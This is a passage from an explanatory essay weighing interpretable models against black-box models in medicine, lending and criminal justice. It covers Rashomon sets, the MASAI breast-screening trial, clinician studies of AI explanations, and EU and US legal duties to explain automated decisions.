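With r = 1%, 460 models are enough for a 99% chance. With r = 0.1%, it takes about 4,600. But real rule lists and points scores are not a random sample of neural networks or forests, so all of them could be poor. In this theorem, "simpler" means only that a model belongs to a smaller class, not that people can read it.

Semenova and colleagues then replace random sampling with two conditions. A small change to a model must have only a small effect on its errors, and every good complex model must have a simple model close to it. Under these conditions, a large enough Rashomon set contains several simple models. The second condition assumes much of what a hospital or court would want to find out, which is whether a simple model can approximate a good complex one. They acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check in practice.

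They suggest a more practical test instead, which is to compare several very different algorithms on the same data. If the algorithms perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for an interpretable model is more likely to succeed. The Broward County data show this pattern. Analysts still have to do the search to find out whether a good interpretable model exists.

A large Rashomon set also has a drawback for the people being assessed, because equally accurate models can make different predictions about the same person. In about three of the ten CORELS runs, the list had a fourth rule, which predicted a new charge for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. A 24-year-old with two prior offences would therefore get a different prediction depending on which tenth of the records the team had set aside.

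### The effect of noise

Decisions about people may be especially likely to have large Rashomon sets because the outcomes are noisy. Whether someone commits another crime can depend on things nobody recorded or could predict, such as whether they find a job. A simple calculation shows why noise makes models look more alike. If each outcome in the data flips with probability ρ, a model with error rate e gets an error rate of

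ρ + (1 − 2ρ) · e

Suppose a black box is wrong in 10% of cases and a rule list in 20%. If 20% of outcomes flip at random, the two models' error rates become 26% and 32%, so the gap falls from 10 percentage points to 6.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe a longer path from noise to simple models:

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. In the example, the variance of the black box's errors, e(1 − e), rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
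2. This makes performance on the training data a worse guide to performance on new cases.
3. Analysts notice the difference when they test their models, and choose a simpler class of models that holds up better.
4. A larger share of the models in the simpler class are close to the best in that class, so analysts can find a good one more easily and may find an even simpler one.

The paper proves the first step for several kinds of noise. It supports the second with an upper limit on the difference between training and test errors, and this limit grows with the variance. For the third, experiments on four datasets showed that smaller decision trees did best in testing after outcomes were flipped at random. The paper proves the fourth step for decision trees under certain assumptions and reports observing it in all 19 datasets examined, using trees or linear models. It acknowledges that the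 link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

The fourth step also can't show that a simple model matches a complex one, because it compares each model only with the best in its own class. A class of equally inaccurate models would have a Rashomon ratio of 100%. The case for simple models therefore depends on the third step, where analysts compare different classes on new data. If the complex class does better, the theory gives no reason to reject it.

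The source of the noise also matters. If the outcomes themselves are unpredictable, the gap between the two models really is smaller. Recording errors, however, can make two models look nearly equal when one is more accurate. If clerks recorded 20% of the outcomes wrongly, a rule list that is wrong about the true outcomes 10 points more often than the black box would appear only 6 points worse.

### Newer black boxes

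Rudin compared interpretable models with the black boxes of 2019, and some newer black boxes are more accurate. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) notes that large comparisons have consistently ranked forests and boosted trees as the best general-purpose methods for tables, and that TabPFN, a neural network, is the most accurate on small and medium datasets. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, which means its developers train it once in advance. A user then gives it a table of past cases with their outcomes, and it predicts the outcomes of new cases without retraining.

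Several results from 2026 put these models ahead of boosted trees:

- In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN had an average score of 0.854 on 49 datasets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees.
- In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the latest version, TabPFN-3, ranked borrowers by their risk of default more accurately than the boosted-tree program CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets.
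- *TabPFN-3* (2026), the developers' own report, says that the model beat every other method on a benchmark of 51 datasets, including combinations of carefully tuned models. Its rating was 72 Elo points above that of its predecessor. On the usual Elo scale, this means it would win about 60% of head-to-head comparisons.

These figures compare black boxes only with each other, so they don't show how far behind an interpretable model would be. But they do mean that a rule list that matches boosted trees may still do worse than the best black box available. To find out for a particular decision, someone has to test both kinds of model on the relevant data.

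Selbæk and Hammer compared black boxes with additive models directly. They used eight datasets with yes-or-no outcomes and measured performance by AUC, another name for AUROC. For a disease, it is the chance that a random patient who has it scores higher than a random patient who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They also scored the predictors they had rebuilt from explanations:

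| Predictor | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 |
| Additive model | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP explanations | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME explanations | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black boxes' higher accuracy to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, a drug might be dangerous only for patients with weak kidneys. The additive model can't represent this because it is a sum of one-variable curves. Neither can an explanation that gives each feature a separate effect, and the predictors rebuilt from such explanations did no better than the additive model. A hospital that uses a black box with these explanations gets the extra accuracy, but its doctors can't see where it comes from.

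The size of the gap is uncertain. Only three of the eight datasets are medical, and the others cover subjects such as spam email and wine quality. The black-box figure is an average over four types of model, so a user who picked the best type for each dataset could do better. But designers might recover some of the lost accuracy by adding a few two-variable terms to an additive model, and they could still show each term as a readable chart.

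### What the gap could mean for 10,000 patients

An AUC gap of 0.017 sounds small, but it could affect dozens of patients in 10,000. AUC alone doesn't determine how many, so the calculation needs some assumptions:

- 1,000 of the 10,000 patients have the disease.
- Doctors set each model's threshold so that 10% of the healthy patients, or 900 people, get a false alarm.
- The scores of sick patients and of healthy patients each follow a bell curve, and both curves have the same width.

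If the centres of the two curves are d standard deviations apart, then

AUC = Φ(d/√2) and share of sick patients found = Φ(d − 1.28)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and 1.28 is the threshold that 10% of healthy patients exceed. The results are:

| Model | AUC | d | Sick patients found | Sick patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 | 1.96 | 751 | 249 |
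| Additive model | 0.900 | 1.81 | 702 | 298 |
| Linear model | 0.883 | 1.68 | 656 | 344 |

The additive model misses 49 more sick patients than the black box. Doctors could lower its threshold to find 751, as many as the black box does, but about 1,150 healthy patients would then get false alarms instead of 900. If only 100 of the 10,000 patients were sick, the additive model would miss about five more than the black box.

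A real hospital could see a larger or smaller difference. AUC averages over all thresholds, so the additive model might do just as well at the threshold doctors use. The calculation also assumes that both models work as well in the hospital as they did in testing. If the black box relies on a shortcut, such as a tag on X-rays from one clinic, it could lose far more than 0.017 when that clinic changes its equipment. Doctors are more likely to notice such a fault in a model they can read. The hospital therefore has to weigh the additive model's measured loss of accuracy against the risk of hidden faults in the black box, which is much harder to measure.

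### Interpretable models for images

Rule lists and additive models don't suit images, because a single pixel means very little. Rudin's alternative is a prototype network, which classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. To identify a bird, it works like this:

1. During training, the network selects typical image parts for each species, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. These are the prototypes.
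2. Given a new photograph, it finds the part that best matches each prototype and calculates how similar they are.
3. It multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each species. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

For example, if the photograph has a similarity of 0.9 to a sparrow's head, with a weight of 2, and 0.5 to a sparrow's throat, with a weight of 1, the sparrow's total is 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.3. The explanation shows the matching image parts and this sum. The network uses the same sum to classify the image, so there is no surrogate whose result could differ from the network's.

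Rudin reports that prototype networks are harder to train than ordinary ones, but have been about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. People can follow the final sum, but the similarities in it come from the layers of an ordinary neural network, and nobody can follow how those layers calculate them. A viewer can see that the network matched two pictures of heads, but not whether it did so because of their shape, their colour or the leaves behind them. Even Rudin says only that one prototype "seems to be comparing the bird's head". In a medical image, a doctor could see that the network had matched two patches of lung and still not know whether it was responding to disease or to the brightness of the scan.

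### Interpretable language models

Madsen and colleagues built a language model on a similar principle. Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, has 8 billion parameters and learned to fill in missing words in text. Just before the output, the designers placed a module that represents the text as a combination of concepts. The model's score for each possible word is then an exact sum:

score = contributions of labelled concepts + contribution of unlabelled concepts + remainder

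The unlabelled part is necessary because no list of labels covers everything in a text. To create the labels, the team extracted tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained a program to mark those concepts in over a trillion tokens of text. They also made it easy for a user to strengthen or suppress a concept and see how the output changes.

The team trained language models with and without concepts across a thousandfold range of computing power, and found that adding concepts carried a small penalty that did not grow with scale. The concept module contains 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and they expect this share to fall below 1% in the largest models. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B's average score was within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This is a good result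 for the amount of training, but it does not show that an interpretable model can match the best language models, which are far more capable than any of these.

The exact sum shows how much each concept contributed to a word, but not whether the concept matches its label. If the labelling program marked every text that mentions a drug as "medical advice", the model could learn to use that concept for drug names. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts matched their labels better as the models grew. A user can also test a label by suppressing the concept and checking whether the medical advice disappears. If it does, the concept affects medical advice, but it may also have other effects that the label doesn't cover. As with the prototype network, the layers that determine which concepts are present remain a black box.

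### Problems that readable models still have

A model can have a readable form and still be too large to understand. Rudin notes that older methods for building decision trees may produce trees with 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. An additive model for the spam data in Selbæk and Hammer's tests could have 57 curves, one for each input. A reader could check any one curve but would struggle to keep all of them in mind. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle only about seven items at once.

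People can also misread a short model as an account of what causes the outcome. The CORELS list above predicts no new charge for a 20-year-old woman with three prior offences. It predicts a new charge once she turns 21 and no new charge again once she turns 23, even if her record stays the same. It is implausible that the danger she poses rises and falls this way. Angelino and colleagues warn that their lists only make predictions and can't be used to set policy. A judge or defence lawyer reading the list can quickly spot this oddity, though, and object to it.

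A readable formula also doesn't prevent input errors. Angelino and colleagues mention that officials miscalculated the Public Safety Assessment, a published risk score with only nine factors, in serious criminal cases. Shorter models still leave fewer chances for such mistakes. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, a form with 130 answers has a 73% chance of at least one error, compared with about 9% for nine answers and 3% for the three facts in the CORELS list. This comparison may be unfair to COMPAS, since equivant says its risk assessment uses only six inputs, which would make the chance of an error about 6%.

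## Can a model be trusted on its track record instead?

People can trust a model on its track record if somebody has tested the same version for the same task on a similar population. Doctors rely on this kind of evidence for many drugs, and it now exists for at least one black box, a program that helps radiologists read breast scans. A track record is weaker evidence about small groups and changed conditions, and it doesn't help a person challenge a wrong decision about them.

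### Treatments that nobody could explain

Doctors used aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have prescribed lithium as a mood stabilizer for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Some philosophers conclude that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, showing that something works matters more than explaining why.

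They add that a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because of a theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from coming back. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers also expected high doses of certain vitamins to prevent lung cancer, but they stopped one trial early because the people taking the vitamins developed lung cancer and died at higher rates than those who weren't.

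The comparison with drugs sets a demanding standard for black boxes. About half of the drugs that reach the last stage of clinical trials fail there, despite promising earlier results, and few predictive models have faced a test that hard. Matching old records is weaker evidence, closer to a drug's success in the laboratory.

### Reliability as a reason to believe

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a theory called computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing a model's result if the model gives trustworthy results most of the time. For example, a doctor could believe the chemotherapy dose that a black box recommends without knowing how it calculated the dose. The evidence that a model is reliable comes from four sources:

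- tests of its outputs against known solutions and experimental data
- checks on whether a result depends on some arbitrary choice in building the model
- the past successes and failures of the methods behind it
- the judgement of experts in the field

Durán and Jongsma also argue that a doctor who uses a second model to explain the black box needs a reason to believe the second model, which may be just as hard to follow. This is a fair objection to a heatmap from a procedure that the doctor doesn't understand. It is weaker against a short decision tree, because the doctor can read the tree and count how often it matches the black box. It doesn't apply to an interpretable model, which needs no second model to explain it.

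People can agree that a prediction is reliable and still disagree about what to do. Suppose a model predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the prediction and are trying to keep the baby safe. Durán and Jongsma therefore call reliability "necessary but not sufficient" for acting on a result.

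The argument also works only if the track record is good. In a footnote, Durán and Jongsma describe COMPAS as "a highly accurate AI system", although it was wrong about a third of the people in the Broward County data. A judge who knew that figure would still have good reason to ask why a particular defendant scored high.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reach a similar practical conclusion, although they share much of Rudin's distrust of explanations. They argue that current methods can't be relied on to explain decisions about individual patients. As Hatherley and colleagues summarize one of their points, even a correct account of how a model reached its output doesn't show that the doctor should accept it. But they ask for thorough validation of black boxes, both on the developers' own data and elsewhere,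 rather than a ban, and they warn against making explanations a condition of use.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence for this position comes from breast screening. MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomized trial to put AI into a mammography screening programme. It used Transpara, a commercial program built on a convolutional neural network (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). Nobody can fully follow such a network's computation.

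Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two procedures. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the AI group:

1. Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists could also use the program's output to help them find cancers.

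An interim analysis covered the first 80,033 women. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). A later analysis found 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

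Finding more cancers is not enough, because a program could find many harmless tumours and still miss dangerous ones. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and which doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, reading, published the final results:

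| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that the AI procedure was not much worse than the usual one, which meant ruling out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The procedure therefore passed by a small margin, but the result doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

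The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it mostly reflects the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

With as many interval cancers as the control group, the AI group would still have had a sensitivity of 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76) = 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement would have remained.

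Counting both kinds, doctors diagnosed about 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the control group. Random assignment should have made the true number of cancers nearly equal in the two groups. Unless the difference is due to chance, the extra 1.2 per 1,000 must be cancers that doctors would otherwise have found later, or ones that would never have caused harm. The expert panel favours the first explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds could test this, since the control group should catch up if the AI group's cancers were found earlier.

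The trial supports using a black box that nobody can explain. Researchers didn't need to explain the network to show that, in this programme, the AI procedure saved almost half of the reading work without a large increase in missed cancers. But at least one radiologist read every scan, so the result applies to radiologists working with the AI, not to the AI alone. The trial also compared the black box only with current practice, so it leaves open Rudin's question of whether an interpretable model could have done as well.

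### Groups too small for the trial to check

A good average can hide a badly served group in a trial, as it can in an explanation, so Gommers and colleagues also reported sensitivity by age, breast density and type of cancer. Sensitivity was higher with AI across ages and densities, and for invasive cancers (those that have spread into the surrounding tissue), but not for non-invasive ones. For women with extremely dense breasts, it was 71.1% with AI and 60% without (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Even with AI, screening missed a larger share of these women's cancers than average.

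Reporting by group works less well for small groups. Suppose 5% of women have an unusual feature in their scans, and the AI procedure doubles their rate of interval cancers from 1.76 to 3.52 per 1,000. In a trial the size of MASAI, each arm would include about 2,650 of these women. The researchers would expect about five interval cancers among them in the control group and nine in the AI group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overall rate would rise by only 5%, well within the 20% limit. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, the trial would need about 14,000 such women in each arm.

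Larger trials can reach that number. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that a trial launched in November 2026 will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. If half of them were assigned to AI, a group making up 5% of the women would have about 17,500 members in each arm. Researchers would still have to identify the group and record who belongs to it.

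### When the population or the software changes

A good record can also go out of date. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, reply to Durán and Jongsma with the example of a toxic factory that causes severe cancers in one postcode. A model correctly learns to treat unclear scans from that postcode as more serious. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model may keep doing this, and patients may have unnecessary operations.

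Véliz and colleagues also question the comparison with aspirin. Aspirin works the same way from year to year, but many models change as they receive new data. Even a model that doesn't learn after release can be replaced by a new version. The MASAI trial used Transpara 1.7, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on past scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, the rates were almost equal, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The update seems to have been an improvement, but MASAI could not have shown that in advance.

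Monitoring after release can catch some of these changes, though a single clinic may have too few cases. A clinic that screens 20,000 women a year would expect 31 interval cancers among them at MASAI's rate. A 20% increase would add about six, which is close to the random variation from year to year. The clinic would need more than three years of screening for the excess to reach two standard deviations, and some of the cancers would take up to two more years to appear. A national programme that screened a million women a year would expect 1,550 interval cancers, and a 20% increase would add 310, which would be obvious from a single year's screening. Clinics can also watch for earlier signs, such as a sudden change in the share of scans with the top score.

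Monitoring would be less useful in the factory example. If surgeons remove tumours that would never have become dangerous, the patients do well and the model's record looks good. Véliz and colleagues argue that only a randomized trial can reveal this overtreatment, because it shows what happens to similar patients without the model.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

In lending and criminal justice, part of the record is usually missing. Suppose a lender's model approves 800 of 1,000 applicants, and 760 of them repay. The lender can report that 95% of its approvals were correct. But it never finds out how many of the 200 rejected applicants would have repaid, and the 95% figure would be the same whether that number was 20 or 180. The lender could find out by approving a random sample of the people its model rejects, though it would lose money on some of those loans. A court would find it much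 harder to justify releasing defendants at random. MASAI avoided this problem because the researchers could count later cancers in women whose scans had been cleared.

A model can also have a good record of predicting something other than what a decision depends on. One neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than other models. It correctly rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. But a doctor who used the prediction to decide who could safely go home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

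Defenders of the reliability argument reply that hospitals should use a model only for the exact task it was tested on. This would have prevented the harm, but checking the network's predictions against past deaths would not have revealed the problem. Researchers noticed it because a readable set of rules learned from the same data included the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. A trial of the network as a tool for sending patients home might also have revealed the problem, but only after some patients had become seriously ill.

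### Challenging a single decision

Knowing that a lender's model is right 95% of the time does little to help an applicant who thinks it wrongly rejected her, because she needs to show that her case is among the other 5%. If her file lists a debt that isn't hers, the lender can correct it and run the model again without explaining the decision. But if she has just started a better-paid job, she needs to know whether the model uses job information before she can argue that something was left out.

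Véliz and colleagues raise a similar problem in medicine. If a black box recommends a course of chemotherapy, the patient and doctor can't tell whether the recommendation assumes that a longer life is worth more pain. Durán and Jongsma answer that the system should list several suitable treatments, with their risks, so that the patient can choose. They think the problem comes from the lack of choice, not the model's opacity. This answer is reasonable for patients, who can refuse a treatment. But loan applicants and defendants can't choose a different decision, so a list of options can't replace reasons for them.

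### Do explanations help doctors catch mistakes?

Explanations would be a useful addition to a track record if they helped people notice when a usually reliable model was wrong. Balagopalan and colleagues had to assume what effect poor explanations have on decisions, but other researchers have tested the effect of explanations on doctors.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They first assessed two patients without AI, and were right 73.0% of the time. They then assessed six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately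 biased. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations. The changes from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a useful benefit is still possible. But the explanations clearly did not undo the harm, even though they showed the model's fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over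 80.

These results are a problem for people who defend explanations, but also for people who rely on track records. Durán and Jongsma want doctors to assess a model's recommendations and not follow them blindly. The clinicians in this study had the X-rays and the patients' histories, and the biased model still misled them. A hospital might not notice from its averages. If the model were biased for one patient in ten and worked normally for the rest, the average change in accuracy without explanations would be about

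0.9 × 2.9 − 0.1 × 11.3 = +1.5 points.

The hospital's record would show a small improvement, while accuracy for a tenth of its patients fell by 11 points.

More recent evidence on explanations is mixed and often weak. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, found a low risk of bias in only eight (15.7%) of the studies it assessed. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with its predictions, and then with SmoothGrad maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% when the maps were added. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant, and some of it may have come from seeing the scans again. In another of the eight, 118 people rated counterfactual explanations above LIME for understanding, trust and satisfaction. But they were not medical experts,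 and people can be satisfied with an explanation without making better decisions.

Some positive results come from tests in which the model is never wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) included only cases where the AI's advice was correct, so anything that persuaded people to follow the advice, even a meaningless explanation, would have improved their accuracy. This is a real concern, because in an experiment cited by Hatherley and colleagues, explanations with no information produced about as much reported trust as genuine ones. The radiologists' 4.7-point improvement with maps is stronger evidence for explanations, since they also became more likely to overrule the model when it was wrong.

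### Do readable models help people catch mistakes?

Rudin's alternative faces a similar difficulty. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. In the first, 1,250 people were randomly assigned to five groups. One group had no model. The others saw a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and either saw its formula or didn't. All four versions gave the same predictions for the apartments in the test, so any difference between these groups had to come from how the model was presented.

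People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. This didn't make them more willing to follow the model on ordinary apartments, although it was more accurate than they were and following it would have helped. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see a formula were less likely to correct these mistakes than people who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices, closer to those in the rest of the United States, gave much the same results.

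The likely reason is that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, people made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those with a formula corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared among people who saw a note that the apartment was unusual. When the team looked back at the first two experiments, they found that the eight-fact formula had produced the worst results on several measures, which also suggests that people had too much to read.

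These people were not property experts, and they were judging one apartment after another, so the experiments don't show that a specialist who studies a model before anyone uses it would miss its faults. People found the faulty asthma rule, for example, by reading a model. But the results do count against the idea that a judge or doctor will catch a model's mistakes in individual cases just because they can see its formula. The note about unusual apartments helped more than the formula did, and a hospital could add the same kind of warning to a black box.

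## What does the law require, and should it forbid black boxes?

The main legal duties to explain a decision in the European Union and the United States don't forbid black-box models. They allow short and incomplete explanations, but the strictest of them require everything an explanation states to be true. An approximate explanation can therefore break the law in the cases where it is wrong, even if it is accurate on average. Rudin proposes banning black boxes from some decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The ban could work for models that use tables of facts about people, if someone other than the seller compares the models, but it would not restrict a black box that outperforms every interpretable model.

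### A refused phone contract in Vienna

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an important decision about them solely by automated means. In 2019 Rudin wrote that it was unclear whether such an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

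A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a bad risk in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". But the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, so the explanation did not fit the decision.

The CJEU held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form, so the explanation must be accurate as well as clear. A company isn't excused from this duty because its calculations are complex. Sending the customer a complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough either, because neither is concise and intelligible. A points score short enough to read would probably meet the requirement.

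The judgment sets no minimum fidelity, and it may not need one, because the right belongs to each person. If a surrogate matches the black box for 98 customers out of 100, the other two may still receive false explanations. A company can leave out details to keep an explanation short, but it can't name a factor that the model didn't use. This favours explanations that contain fewer claims. The CJEU suggests telling the customer how much a change in her data would have changed the result, which the company can find out by rerunning the model. But she must also be able to understand which of her data the model used, so telling her only about her debts would probably not be enough if the model also used her address.

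CK also needed a way to check what the agency told her. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the agency to give her the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the year around her own. For disputed material, the CJEU instead requires a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria can't apply its general rule that trade secrets override the right of access. Review by an authority or court suits the problem because an authority can demand all the information it needs, while a customer with a list of recorded scores often can't tell whether an explanation is right. The Vienna court has to decide CK's case, because the CJEU only interprets EU law, according to its press release, *Automated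 credit assessment* (2025).

A company can't avoid the duty by having someone else make the final decision. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender or other third party "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The rule probably doesn't cover a radiologist who reads every scan and treats the program's score as one piece of evidence.

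### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 13 requires the companies that supply these systems to design them so that the organizations using them can interpret the output. The instructions for use must be correct and understandable, and must state how accurate the system is. But Article 13 sets no minimum fidelity for an explanation of a single output.

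Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision that an organization takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system has the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right is broader than the GDPR right in one respect, because it applies even if a human makes the decision. The explanation must be intelligible, but Article 86 doesn't explicitly require it to be accurate, although a court would hardly accept a false explanation as meaningful.

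Neither article helps a rejected loan applicant much in December 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 to listed sensitive uses, including credit scoring and some tools for courts and police, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices. The European Commission can also limit Article 13 for these products where other EU law gives equal protection.

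It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, still gives 2 August 2026 as the act's general starting date, except for provisions with their own dates. Article 86 has no date of its own, so read literally, it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems on the act's list of sensitive uses, and the rules the EU postponed include those that classify a system as high-risk. A company could argue that the right doesn't cover any systems until December 2027, and it is uncertain how a court would rule.

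The act applies to a high-risk system already on the market when these rules start only if its design later changes significantly. If a lender's model qualifies for this exemption, the lender could keep using it after 2027 without meeting either article. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives companies a reason to keep an old design, even if a new one would be easier to explain. It doesn't affect the GDPR, so a customer like CK keeps her right to an explanation.

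### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires US lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. The lender must state the principal reasons, and can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The regulation's official interpretation says the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. It doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. An accurate reason such as "length of residence" can therefore be lawful even if the applicant has no idea why it matters.

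The official interpretation also accepts more than one way to choose the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who barely passed, or with the average for all applicants. These can give different answers even for a points score that anyone can read, as in this invented example:

| | Payment record | Debt | Length of credit history |
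|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicant | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Average for people who barely passed | 25 | 22 | 12 |
| Average for all applicants | 35 | 24 | 20 |

The applicant lost the most points on debt (7) if she is compared with people who barely passed, but on her payment record (15) if she is compared with all applicants. Both statements are accurate. An interpretable model makes them easy to check, but it doesn't determine which is "the reason". A black box has no separate points for each factor, so the lender first has to create them with a method such as SHAP, which can add its own errors.

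The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, applied the rule to complex models in a 2022 circular. It said that lenders must follow the rule even if they don't understand their models. It also warned that post hoc explanations are approximations, and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy, which may not be possible for some models. In a second circular, in 2023, the Bureau told lenders not to choose the closest reason on a sample form if it wasn't the real reason. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 and can withdraw others, so the current status of both circulars is worth checking. Lenders would have to give accurate reasons even without the circulars, because the regulation and its official interpretation require it.

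### Sentencing with a secret score

Eric Loomis, whose sentencing report included high COMPAS scores, argued that he could not challenge their accuracy because the formula was secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2016, reasoning that he could check the answers about his record, and that the sentencing judge had seen the same report and knew no more about the formula than he did. But if the judge knew no more about the formula than Loomis did, neither of them could find an error in it.

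The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that support the sentence. Sentencing reports with COMPAS scores must also carry written warnings:

- The developer keeps the method secret.
- The scores describe groups of offenders and can't identify a particular person who will reoffend.
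- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates minority offenders as riskier than it should.
- Nobody had yet tested the tool on Wisconsin's own population.
- Its developer designed it for decisions about treatment and supervision, not for sentencing.

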